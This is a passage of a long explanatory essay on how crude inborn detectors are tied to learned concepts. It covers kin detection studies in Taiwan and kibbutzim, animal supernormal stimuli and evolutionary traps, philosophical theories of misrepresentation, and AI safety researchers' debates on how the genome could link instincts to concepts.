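A stable or traditional family might also produce both more years together and stronger disapproval of incest. However, the researchers found that disapproval rose with years spent with an opposite-sex sibling but not with a same-sex one, although the same-sex group had only 30 people. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found an effect of years with a same-sex sibling but not with an opposite-sex one. It suggests that its participants reacted more strongly to incest involving a sister because pregnancy would be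 a greater burden on her, but its sample was too small to test this.

Six other follow-ups, in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, were more favourable. They again found that both signals predicted helping, while seeing one's father care for a newborn made no difference. Researchers still disagree about timing. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years of living together usually predicted people's reactions better than the age at which they started living together. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found evidence for a sensitive period, as in imprinting. Among men without the first signal, those less than about three years apart in age from their sister had a stronger aversion to incest.

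### Girls adopted as future wives

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with one another, now called the Westermarck effect. The best places to look for it are those where unrelated children grow up together, because the signal (a shared childhood) is present without the target (a sibling).

Until the mid-twentieth century, many families in Taiwan adopted a baby girl and raised her as a wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf called this a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the couple usually met for the first time on their wedding day. According to Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion*, one woman told Wolf that she had given away all five of her daughters and raised wives for her five sons. Many women nursed the girls they adopted. A small boy in such a family saw his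 mother care for a newborn girl and then grew up with the girl, so he had both signals that she was his sister.

In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Wolf drew on household registers covering more than 20,000 marriages. Women adopted early had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. He also asked the relatives and neighbours of 551 women about the women's affairs. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had an affair.

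The effect was stronger the earlier the girl arrived. Women adopted before their first birthday had 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 210 for those adopted at two, 238 at four and 266 at nine. If the girl arrived as a baby, the boy's age made no difference unless he was eight or older when she arrived, in which case fertility was much higher. In about 5% of minor marriages the girl arrived before her future husband was born, and fertility was nearly as low when he was the baby as when she was. Wolf concluded that the effect depends mainly on the age of the younger partner, but he could not explain why a husband's aversion should depend on how old his wife was when they met.

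The two signals offer a partial explanation. An older boy who sees his mother nurse the girl doesn't need to rely on how long they have lived together. The girl has only that signal, and it is stronger the earlier she arrives. But boys of eight seem to have been less affected, even though they would also have seen their mothers nurse the girl. Wolf thinks this may be because they did not play with her.

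*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) describes several explanations from critics that don't involve kin detection. Families often treated the adopted girls harshly and favoured their sons, so the girls may have resented their future husbands. Minor marriages also had low status and attracted ridicule. According to another critic, Dwight Read, the children grew up as brother and sister and found out otherwise only around the time of the marriage, which required them to break a taboo they had learned.

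All minor marriages had low status, so status can't easily explain why the girl's age at adoption mattered. Resentment and the habit of being brother and sister could, since both would have had longer to develop in a girl who arrived earlier. Fertility is also an indirect measure of attraction. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) points out that couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average. In a smaller study in Lebanon, the anthropologist Justine McCabe found that marriages between the children of two brothers, who often grow up together, produced 23% fewer children than other marriages and had four times the divorce rate. Shor and Simchai also object to using fertility as a measure of attraction in this study.

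### Growing up on a kibbutz

Nobody arranged marriages in the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities. Until the 1980s, children in most kibbutzim lived from birth in a children's house with others of about the same age, and spent only two to four hours each afternoon with their parents. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of these couples had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher calculated that chance alone would produce about 4% such marriages in small groups, or roughly 110. He believed parents would have welcomed these matches, and concluded that growing up together had made the children avoid one another as partners.

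Others have questioned both the calculation and the conclusion. Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data and found that the number of marriages was close to the number expected given the other partners available. Most people from kibbutzim also served in the army before they married, and met potential partners there. Several researchers who had studied kibbutzim described strong disapproval of sexual relationships between adolescents, particularly within a peer group.

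Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults who had each spent at least their first six years in one kibbutz peer group. A third remembered strong sexual attraction to at least one peer, and another fifth remembered moderate attraction. Forty-three per cent had been indifferent, and only two people, both women, reported aversion. But just three had had consensual intercourse with a peer. Half mentioned not wanting to damage the group as a reason for their lack of interest or for not acting on their attraction. One woman, who was in her twenties when she dated a former classmate, recalled that other kibbutz people asked her whether this was incest.

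The interviewees may have exaggerated their attraction to please the interviewers, though Shor and Simchai think they were more likely to play it down because kibbutz society disapproved of it. Another objection was that the younger interviewees had not had a traditional kibbutz childhood, since families were by then moving children's beds back home. Shor and Simchai replied in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012) that all their interviewees had slept, eaten and showered in the communal house until at least the age of six.

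A more serious problem is that the interviews had no comparison group. The typical interviewee had about six peers of the opposite sex, and attraction to any one of them counted. If attraction to each peer were equally likely and independent of the others, a chance of about 11% per peer would produce the result. That could be far below the rate for other acquaintances, or about the same. The interviews do show that growing up together doesn't reliably produce the aversion Westermarck predicted, but they can't show that it leaves attraction unchanged.

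Lieberman and another psychologist, Lobel, surveyed 49 people who had grown up on the kibbutzim. Those who had lived with their peers for longer were more willing to help them. On a scale from −10 for strong aversion to 10 for strong attraction, the men in Lieberman and Lobel's two samples averaged −2.05 and −1.39. Men who had lived with a female peer for longer found her less attractive, but Shor reports the opposite relationship for women. The ratings varied a lot, and they reflect how participants felt as adults, often years after the group had separated.

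One result from the same survey is hard to explain with the two-signal model. Participants rated the wrongness of various acts from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76, and sex between two kibbutz classmates averaged 8.86. Shor and Simchai's interviewees likewise said their feelings about peers were nothing like their feelings about siblings. Yet kibbutz children spent far more time with peers than with siblings. Shor attributes the difference mainly to the incest taboo, which was as strong on kibbutzim as elsewhere. Lieberman and Lobel suspected that people exaggerated their disgust at sibling incest to seem normal. The first signal may also have had some effect, because children who visited their parents every afternoon could have seen their mother with a new baby.

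Siblings raised entirely apart would be a clearer test, because they are related but have neither signal. Tooby has suggested that they may therefore lack the usual aversion. The closest evidence in the 2007 survey is that younger siblings who had spent fewer years with an older one reported less helping and less aversion, but many of these pairs were probably half- or stepsiblings.

### When feeling and belief disagree

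Someone who grows up with an adopted brother can know that he isn't a blood relative. If the aversion depends only on the signals, that knowledge should make no difference. This would depart from proxy matching as Cannell describes it, in which a more accurate learned concept gradually replaces the crude detector. The person has an accurate concept of a genetic sibling and knows that the adopted brother doesn't fit it, but the aversion to him would remain.

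In *Does morality have a biological basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) controlled for years of living together and found that beliefs about relatedness no longer predicted opposition to incest. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also reports that living together influenced relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness did. In the 2007 survey, Lieberman and colleagues found that younger siblings' years with an older sibling still predicted all three measures of aversion after they controlled for belief, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.33. Belief predicted none of them once they controlled for years together.

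Helping showed a different pattern. Its correlation with belief was still 0.29 after the researchers controlled for years together, while its correlation with years together was only 0.12 after they controlled for belief. If a single index that ignores belief controlled both reactions, belief should not affect just one of them. Perhaps people help a sibling partly out of a sense of duty, which depends on what they know, while disgust doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way. The index would then be only one of several influences on helping.

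The statistical comparison also gives years an advantage over belief. The two were closely correlated (0.64 to 0.71), but the survey recorded belief in only three categories (full, half, and step or adoptive) and years on a much finer scale. When two correlated measures are used to predict the same effect, the coarser one tends to look like the weaker predictor.

The most direct test used only people with an older step- or adoptive sibling, all of whom knew they were unrelated. Years of living together correlated with helping at 0.38 in 22 pairs, and with men's disgust at 0.47 in 16 pairs. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the kin detection system prevails when it conflicts with belief, but the samples are small for such a strong conclusion. The usual 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.05 to 0.69 and from −0.03 to 0.78, so either correlation could be zero.

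Even a larger sample would not rule out the possibility that a man's disgust towards his stepsister comes from the family role and the taboo attached to it. He can know that she is not a blood relative and still think of her as his sister, more so the longer they have lived together. Kibbutz peers lacked that role, and most of them remembered attraction or indifference, with hardly any disgust. Growing up together therefore probably makes people less attracted to one another, whatever they believe about their relatedness. Shor, a critic of Westermarck's original claim, accepts that it appears to reduce attraction. There is much less evidence that the signals alone can produce the disgust people feel towards a real brother or sister.

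## Animals misled by the signals they rely on

An imprinted chick follows a hen it has learned to recognise, so it no longer depends only on its inborn liking for heads and movement. Much animal behaviour has no such learned stage, and a fixed detector triggers the same action whenever the correlate appears. Ethologists, who study natural animal behaviour, call such a correlate a sign stimulus. They often show animals fakes that present the correlate without the thing it normally indicates, which reveals what the detector responds to.

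### What makes a frog jump

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. They placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of one of the frog's eyes and used a magnet behind it to move objects across its inner surface. They found four main kinds of fibre, each responding to a different pattern, such as a sharp edge or a general dimming.

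One kind of fibre, the convexity detectors, responded to dark objects up to about three degrees across, roughly two fingers' width at arm's length, but not to the straight edge of something large. Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and these fibres did not respond. The fibres responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. The researchers were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

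Lettvin and colleagues wrote that a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, and will leap at anything the size of an insect that moves like one. Philosophers later turned this into a story about a frog that snaps at lead pellets. But Lettvin and colleagues reported no feeding tests or counts of snaps, and recordings from the optic nerve can't show which fibres trigger the leap. The recordings do show that a detector can have strict requirements for size, shape, contrast and movement, and still respond regardless of whether the object is edible.

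### The gull chick and the striped rod

Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. When their chicks peck at the patch, the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 the ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed young chicks various models and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked more often at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill. A fake that gets a stronger response than the real thing is called a *supernormal stimulus*.

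Tinbergen's better-known result is that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours, but in his original data they pecked more at a black patch, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues explain in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). Tinbergen blamed his design, in which the chicks saw the red patch more often than the others and may have become used to it. He then compared red and black patches shown equally often, found that the chicks preferred red, and used this result to correct the earlier figures. According to a news report copied on the photo blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he mentioned the correction at first but had stopped by the time of his 1951 and 1953 books. The preference for red is probably real, but the ranking of colours in those books depends on a correction taken from a different experiment.

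The chicks' response to the rod has several possible explanations. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod looks like the parent's bill from where a newly hatched chick crouches in the nest. *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus*, a thesis on a closely related species, tested this idea and found little support. It found some evidence that the chicks also chose food that was red, thin or white-striped. If this preference explains the response, the rod may fit an inborn idea of food better than one of a parent. The thesis could not rule out that the response is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works, with no benefit of its own.

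### Why a detector can respond most to something it never met

The by-product explanation is plausible because natural selection can only adjust a detector to stimuli that animals encounter. Suppose that, among the bills chicks see, pecking harder at redder ones brings more food. Selection will then favour a circuit whose response rises with redness over that range. A chick whose response levelled off beyond that range would have gained nothing, because nests did not contain red rods, and the simplest circuit keeps responding more strongly as redness increases.

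*Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* provides some evidence that the response is graded in this way. The size of the spot on a dummy head, varied within its natural range, strongly affected how much the chicks begged. The experiment did not test sizes outside that range, so it can't show where the increase would stop.

Things an animal should avoid can also push its strongest response away from the things it should approach. In 1959 Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and gave some of them no reward for pecking at a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560. When he later tested these birds with a range of colours, they pecked most at about 540, although 550 was the colour that had brought them food. Psychologists call this peak shift. An older model by Kenneth Spence explains it as the difference between two learned tendencies,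 for example

r(x) = exp(−(x − 550)²/2s²) − k·exp(−(x − 560)²/2s²),

where r is the tendency to peck at wavelength x, s is how widely the bird generalises, and k is the strength of the tendency not to peck. At 550 the first term is flat, because that is its peak, but the second term takes away more as x rises towards 560. The total is therefore already falling at 550, and its peak must lie on the side away from 560.

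Hanson's pigeons learned their preference within a few weeks, while a gull chick's is largely inborn, but selection could produce a similar shift over generations. If the objects that chicks pecked by mistake were mostly duller and thicker than a bill, selection against those pecks would have moved the strongest response towards redder and thinner things. This has not been shown for gulls. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Jack Hailman included a very long, thin bill among his cardboard models of another species, because Tinbergen and Perdeck had found that such a model drew more pecks than a normal one. Properly testing whether selection caused the preference would require knowing which objects wild chicks peck by mistake.

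### Beetles on beer bottles

A detector can fail because its signal is exaggerated, or because a change in the surroundings removes the benefit that used to come with a signal of the usual strength. The ecologists Robertson and Hutto (2006) make this distinction for animals choosing where to live. A bad habitat can become more attractive, an attractive one can become worse, or both can happen at once.

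In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two male jewel beetles trying to mate with a beer bottle near Dongara in Western Australia, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. The males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are larger and can't fly. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) report a small experiment with four bottles. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and the researchers counted six males in all. The beetles ignored a discarded wine bottle nearby. Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the males were attracted to the brown colour and the rows of small bumps on the glass, which reflect light much as a female's pitted wing cases do.

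Six beetles are enough to show that the mistake happens, but too few to show which feature of the bottle causes it. The wine bottle also differed from the beer bottles in more than one way. The experiment didn't give males a choice between a bottle and a female, so it can't show whether the bottle is a supernormal stimulus or just a good enough match.

In an interview in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, the entomologists explain that a male's detector might be so undemanding because sperm takes few resources to make, so an occasional wasted attempt does him little harm. If, to use invented numbers, the benefit of mating with a real female is 100 times the harm of a wasted attempt, a male should try anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a female. This rule probably worked well before there were bottles in the desert. It worked less well once they arrived,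 because they made false alarms both more common and more harmful. The beetles stayed on the glass while ants attacked them, and pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies hatch from water, mate in swarms and lay their eggs back in the water. *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports two seasons of observations beside a mountain creek near Budapest, where six species also swarmed over a nearby road and laid their eggs on it. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs laid on the road die.

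The roads were dry, so the mayflies were not mistaking the shine of a wet road for water. The researchers suspected that polarisation, the tendency of light waves to vibrate in one direction more than in others, attracted them. Light reflected from a smooth, dark, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally, and the researchers already knew that other water insects find water this way. To test the idea, they laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. The table shows the totals for one species over 24 counts on an evening in May 1997, with measurements of the light each material reflected.

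| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | 29 |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | 2 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | 12 |

The cloth was as dark as the plastic and the foil was as shiny, so neither darkness nor shine can explain the difference. Temperature can't either, because the surfaces were equally warm. In another test, a slightly shiny black cloth that polarised 15% of the light attracted a few mayflies. When the researchers carried the black plastic slowly along, the swarm followed it, but when they held it upright, so that the polarisation was no longer horizontal, the mayflies lost interest. When the researchers caught mayflies over the plastic and released them onto other materials, the mayflies went back to the plastic.

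Dry asphalt polarises about 31% of the light it reflects, and smooth, dark patches polarise more than rough, pale ones. In a creek, ripples scatter the direction of the reflection, and some light comes back up from under the surface with the opposite polarisation. Kriska and colleagues therefore describe asphalt as a supernormal stimulus compared with the creek, which would make the road a case of both failures at once. They did not count landings on the creek and the road side by side, so the evidence is indirect. But a few square metres of plastic, which polarises more strongly than asphalt, drew away all the mayflies swarming over the road within tens of metres. The road also has attractions unrelated to imitating water. It lies under open sky, where males can see females above them, and its warmth lets the swarm continue for about 15 minutes longer.

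Many insects that find water by its reflection check the surface after landing and leave if something is wrong. The researchers never saw the mayflies do this, and suggest that the visual signal may be strong enough to suppress the other senses. A second check that failed on different occasions from the first would have saved the eggs, just as extra detectors helped the chick in the made-up hen count.

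### When a trap empties a population

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses the term "evolutionary trap" for when a sudden environmental change makes a formerly reliable cue lead animals to a bad choice. To show that a trap exists, researchers must measure both what the animals prefer and how well they survive or reproduce after choosing it. A trap that kills many individuals may still have little effect on population size.

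A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each female mayfly would leave R daughters that live to breed if she laid all her eggs in the creek, and that a share t of all eggs goes onto the road. The population can hold its numbers if

R × (1 − t) ≥ 1.

If R is 1.5, the population can lose up to a third of its eggs without shrinking. It can often tolerate greater losses when the creek is crowded, because many of the lost young would have died from lack of food or space anyway. For the beetles, t would have to be the share of females that never find a mate, which could stay near zero even if many males died on bottles. Mitchell (2016) reports that the bottles were not considered a threat to the species' survival, although males have since also been attracted to fluorescent safety equipment. But according to Scientific American, nobody had measured the effect on the population by the time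 Gwynne and Rentz won an Ig Nobel Prize for their discovery.

Small populations may be in more danger than large ones. Kokko and Sutherland (2001) modelled animals that prefer a bad habitat to a good one. When there are many animals, the bad habitat fills up and the rest have to use the good one, which keeps the population going. When there are few, they can all fit in the bad habitat. A road has room for every mayfly in the valley, so crowding would not protect even a large population. The road can also mislead mayflies beyond the place where they first meet it. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*, describe female mayflies that fly upstream before laying, turn off at a bridge and continue along the road.

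A population can evolve to stop being misled if some of its members already respond differently and pass the difference on, and if enough of them survive in the meantime. Australian black snakes did so after people introduced the poisonous cane toad in 1935. Phillips and Shine (2006) found that snakes from areas with toads refused to eat them, while snakes from toad-free areas often ate them. The snakes did not learn to avoid toads in laboratory tests, so Phillips and Shine attribute the change to natural selection over fewer than 23 generations. The snakes could adapt because they can detect differences between toads and frogs. Mayflies have a harder problem, because responding only to stronger polarisation would lead them to the road even more reliably. They would need an upper limit on the polarisation they respond to, or a different cue.

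Evolution can also lead a population into a trap. In a Nevada meadow, Singer and Parmesan (2018) followed a butterfly population that switched from its native food plant to plantain, a weed that came with cattle ranching. The butterflies did well and came to depend on plantain. When the ranchers removed the cattle, tall grass shaded the plantain, the caterpillars became too cold, and the population died out. A few years later, butterflies that still used the native plant recolonised the meadow. The preference for plantain was an improvement only while people kept cattle there, and the butterflies could not have learned this from experience.

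### What the frog's signal is about

Philosophers have debated for decades whether the frog mistakes the pellet for a fly. On the simplest theory of meaning, a brain state means whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, so on this theory the state means "fly or pellet" and the frog has made no mistake. A theory of meaning has to allow for error, but this one makes anything that causes the state part of its meaning. Jerry Fodor set out this difficulty, known as the *disjunction problem*, in *Psychosemantics* (1987).

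One remedy is to look at the state's function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood. Similarly, the frog's state might mean whatever it has the function of detecting, even when something else triggers it. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor objected that function does not settle what the state means. Where frogs evolved, nearly all small dark moving things were flies, and the flies were food. A frog that caught a small dark moving thing therefore almost always caught a fly and food, so selection could not favour detecting any one of these over the others.

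Fred Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was that an internal state becomes a representation when it gains control of a movement because of what it indicates, and that it means what it indicated then. The main difficulty is that, on Dretske's strict notion of indicating, a state can't indicate a fly if it also fires, in the same circumstances, when there is no fly. Real detectors have always had some false alarms, like the ten keepers in the invented count of hens. Such a detector may indicate only its own trigger without exception, in which case the frog's state means "small dark moving thing" after all.

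Dretske thought that simple inborn detectors leave the meaning of their states unsettled, and in *Misrepresentation* (1986) he looked to learning for a solution. An animal that can keep learning new signs of a predator, such as its sight, sound and smell, has a state that no single sign explains. The signs have the predator in common. A critic can reply that the state means "any of the signs learned so far", but that meaning would have to change every time the animal learned another sign.

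Ruth Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) defines a signal's content by the systems that use the signal. The content is the condition that must hold for those systems to do their job in the way that helped the animal's ancestors. The frog's tongue and stomach did their job when they took in something nourishing, so the frog's state means "food" and is in error when a pellet triggers it. The signal can have this meaning even if it is usually wrong, as long as it was right often enough to be useful.

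The main objection to Millikan's theory is that it allows an animal to represent things unrelated to anything it can detect. Paul Pietroski (1992) imagined creatures called kimus, which like the colour red. Each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, a kimu that sees red represents something like "no predators here", although it could not recognise a predator if it met one. Millikan can accept this result because she does not require an animal to be able to recognise what its signals are about. Her critics think this gives up the link between what an animal perceives and what it represents.

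In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander argues that a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, and that a system can only respond to features that affect it. The size, shape and movement of prey affect a frog's eye, but its nutritional value doesn't. Neuroscientists also cite these visible features when they explain how frogs and toads catch prey. So on her account, the frog's perceptual state means something like "small dark moving thing". The retinal image affects the system too, but Neander excludes it because the system responds to the image as a means of responding to the object.

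The drawback of Neander's view is that a healthy frog snapping at a pellet makes no perceptual mistake. It has correctly detected a small dark moving thing, which happens not to be food. A frog can still misrepresent on her account, for example if brain damage makes it respond to something large. But the case that made philosophers want a theory of error doesn't count as an error on her account. Neander accepts this, and points out that an action can fail without any false representation behind it.

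The same choice determines what to say about the other animals. All 651 mayfly landings on the black plastic were errors if the mayflies' state means "water", but none were if it means "strongly polarised horizontal light", because the plastic fitted that description better than anything else nearby. The subtitle of Gwynne and Rentz's paper, which says that male beetles "mistake stubbies for females", assumes that the males' state is about females. Calling the striped rod exaggerated likewise takes the parent's bill as the standard. The damage doesn't depend on any theory, since eggs laid on asphalt die whatever the signal meant. Calling water the target agrees with Millikan's answer, because it judges the behaviour by what helped the mayflies' ancestors.

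Learning can provide evidence, from the animal itself instead of its ancestors, that it has made a mistake by its own standards. Around 1960, Jane and Lincoln Brower and their colleagues gave toads live bumblebees. After being stung, many of the toads refused both bumblebees and the harmless flies that look like them, but kept eating other insects. Such a toad has changed its response to a small dark moving thing because of what happened when it caught one. A toad that kept snapping at bumblebees however often they stung it would give much less reason to think it had ever made such a mistake.

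## How inborn reactions attach to learned ideas in people

People fear death, resent cheats and want their friends to admire them. These reactions are widespread enough to look inborn, but an idea usually triggers them, since no sense organ detects a cheat. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that a genome can't hardwire a reaction to such an idea.

Turner starts from an AI system whose designers want it to value trees. Before training, they can't know which of its circuits will represent trees. A genome is in the same position if the human cortex starts out more or less random, as Turner thinks it probably does. Even the general area that handles language varies from person to person. He infers that no gene can build a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death, and he says the same of thoughts about gaining power, cheating on a partner, falling for a swindle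 or meeting someone of higher status. But the cells of the retina are in predictable places, so the genome could connect a detector for cute faces to them and have the detector trigger reward.

The argument leaves three possibilities. The genome may have access to learned concepts through a method that AI designers could copy. It may have access through a method they can't copy. Or it may have no direct access to most of the interesting things people think about, which is what Turner believes. In that case, human values would come from fairly simple inborn machinery, such as the brain's learning rules and a set of rewards for sensory events. That would be encouraging for AI designers, because most people come to care about others even though, on this view, the genome has no direct access to the thought of another person.

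The genome might still specify where to find the concept of a person, if that concept always formed in the same place relative to simpler ones. Turner replies that people blind from birth use large parts of the brain differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about other people. A commenter objects that researchers know too little about how anatomy relates to concepts to be sure that these differences affect the concept of a person.

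Turner allows that evolution could have found a circuit that doesn't rely on position. His estimates of the chance are personal judgements. He first put it below 4%, then raised it to about 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, for the claim that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought. He later lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute in which the psychologist Daniel Lehrman criticised Konrad Lorenz for calling chicks' pecking innate. Lehrman cited evidence that pecking develops from movements the embryo makes inside the egg. This evidence is a good reason to ask how an instinct develops, but it has little bearing on whether a genome can find a concept.

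### Other ways to find a concept

One commenter suggested that a genome could locate a concept by example. In a deliberately silly version, it stores ten pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, connects the inborn reaction to whichever neuron responds most strongly to all ten. More realistically, it could store conditions that the concept has to meet. For death, these could be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to do anything. The conditions have to fit death better than they fit the person's other concepts, but they don't have to define it.

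The difficulty is that illness and sleep are learned concepts too, so the genome would have to find those first. Another participant pointed out that adults often have to explain to children that death isn't a long sleep. If an inborn aversion attached to the concept of death, it should appear as soon as a child grasps that concept. People may also dislike death simply because it would prevent everything else they want. The commenter conceded that fear of death might come from other fears, but thought some of those were abstract enough to need the same explanation. Turner compared the proposal to AI alignment ideas that seem plausible until someone tries them. He also noted that the commenter expected the genome to specify only a few such links, which is close to his own view.

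Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Turner's account starts too late in evolution. Long before the cortex evolved, animals regulated hunger, danger and mating with circuits and chemical signals in the body. The cortex receives these signals through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state, and learns to predict them along with everything else. A thought about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon is therefore already linked to the bodily signals of fear, and the genome doesn't need to make that link. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits. But he asked for evidence that they reach abstract concepts, and he couldn't see how they would make love for one's family any easier to produce.

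Kulveit's account works well for hunger, where the body itself detects the shortage of food, but less well for insults. The cortex can learn to predict the body's response to insults only if something makes the body respond to the first ones, but the older circuits evolved in animals that didn't talk.

Jacob Cannell thinks that proxy matching, his account of how chicks find their mothers, also explains many human drives. Simple detectors for faces, symmetry and body shape could identify the learned concept of an attractive person. Jealousy might need two steps. Attraction would first fix a person's attention on someone, and signs that this someone is interested in others, such as smiles and long looks, would then identify the situation as one to be jealous of. For empathy, the signals would be the facial expressions and tones of voice that accompany emotions. Cannell also suggests that the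 brain estimates kinship from how much of the cortex it devotes to modelling a person, which depends on how familiar that person is.

He supports this with mistakes that crude detectors would probably make, such as attraction to pictures and anger at inanimate objects. But a purely learned reaction could also spread to things that resemble its usual cause, so these mistakes don't show that an inborn detector started the reaction. Turner doubted that Cannell had shown how the genome could find concepts reliably. Cannell replied that the method is only reasonably reliable, and only if the early environment is normal.

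Turner's main objection to all such proposals is that nobody has named a plausible signal for "someone is cheating me". He considered the body's own anger but found it implausible. Anger would also be circular, because something has to recognise the cheating before the anger starts. He thinks imprinting doesn't help either, since a chick's detectors respond to things it can see and hear. Cannell explains why people might evolve to punish cheats even when doing so harms the punisher, but he doesn't say which sensory signal identifies a cheat.

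Part of the disagreement is about words. Ngo pointed out that one person might call a method roundabout while another calls the same method direct specification. To avoid this question, another commenter proposed looking for a gene that changes how its carriers think about power and has no other visible effect. Such a gene would show that the genome can control reactions to particular concepts, whatever the mechanism, but it would be difficult to rule out other effects.

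### From a spider detector to the thought of a spider

Steven Byrnes agrees with Turner that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, but he thinks the brain has special machinery for connecting them to inborn reactions. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem builds the world model and makes plans. The steering subsystem contains fixed rules that the genome specifies, and it supplies rewards and other training signals. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A region full of specialised rules would probably need many cell types, though the count doesn't show that these cells train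 the cortex.

The simplest example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) involves spiders. The brainstem contains a crude spider detector, probably in the superior colliculus, a visual area that works separately from the cortex. The detector responds to simple patterns of blobs and movement, so it sometimes fires at a centipede or a harmless spider and misses a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still.

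When the detector fires, it makes the person jittery and turns their eyes and head towards the spider. It also forces their attention onto what they see. Otherwise, they might go on thinking about something else while their eyes pointed at the spider. Byrnes argues that people imagine things by temporarily disconnecting some visual areas of the cortex from the eyes. Forced attention reconnects these areas, so the spider becomes part of what the person is thinking about.

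A *short-term predictor* then learns which patterns in the cortex accompany the reaction. It receives signals from a large number of cortical neurons, tries to predict whether the brainstem is about to react, and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Byrnes doesn't commit himself to a formula, but a standard learning rule of this type is

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, change in wᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ,

where p is the predicted reaction, xᵢ is 1 if concept i is active and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the strength of that concept's connection, s is 1 if the detector fires, and η is the learning rate. Suppose that η is 0.1 and that a child sees five spiders, each against a different background. If all the connections start at zero, the connection from "spider" reaches 0.41, while the connections from the backgrounds reach 0.10 at most. "Spider" wins because it was there every time. The genome never has to know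 which neurons represent spiders. It only has to build the detector, the predictor and the line that carries the predictor's output back to the brainstem.

Once the connection is strong enough, the thought of a spider can trigger the reaction without a spider in view. If someone tells you there is a spider behind you, the detector doesn't fire, but the predictor does, and the brainstem accepts its output. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, November 2025) explains why this has to work. If only the sight of a spider counted as bad, the brain would soon learn that an unseen spider is fine, and closing your eyes would make you feel better. For an unseen spider to keep counting as bad, the reaction has to extend to it before the brain calculates the reward.

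The predictor stops learning while a person is daydreaming (η falls to zero in the formula). Suppose you are daydreaming about a concert when a spider appears in the corner of your eye. If the predictor learned from whatever you were thinking about, it would attach the jitters to the concert. But forced attention ends the daydream first, and the predictor learns only while you are attending to what you see. The same rule should protect the connection when you daydream about spiders. The detector does not fire during the daydream, so a predictor that was still learning would treat each imagined spider as a false alarm and weaken the connection.

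In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic argued that attention isn't selective enough for this to work. Someone who sees a spider land on an old exercise bike also looks at the bike, but few people become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that the predictor would learn something about the bike. He thinks one fright makes the bike, the basement and the lighting each weak evidence of danger, too weak to notice when the person sees another bike elsewhere. Five frights on five bikes would have a noticeable effect, and many uneventful encounters would remove it. The formula predicts this, since the bike would be a background with a connection of 0.10.

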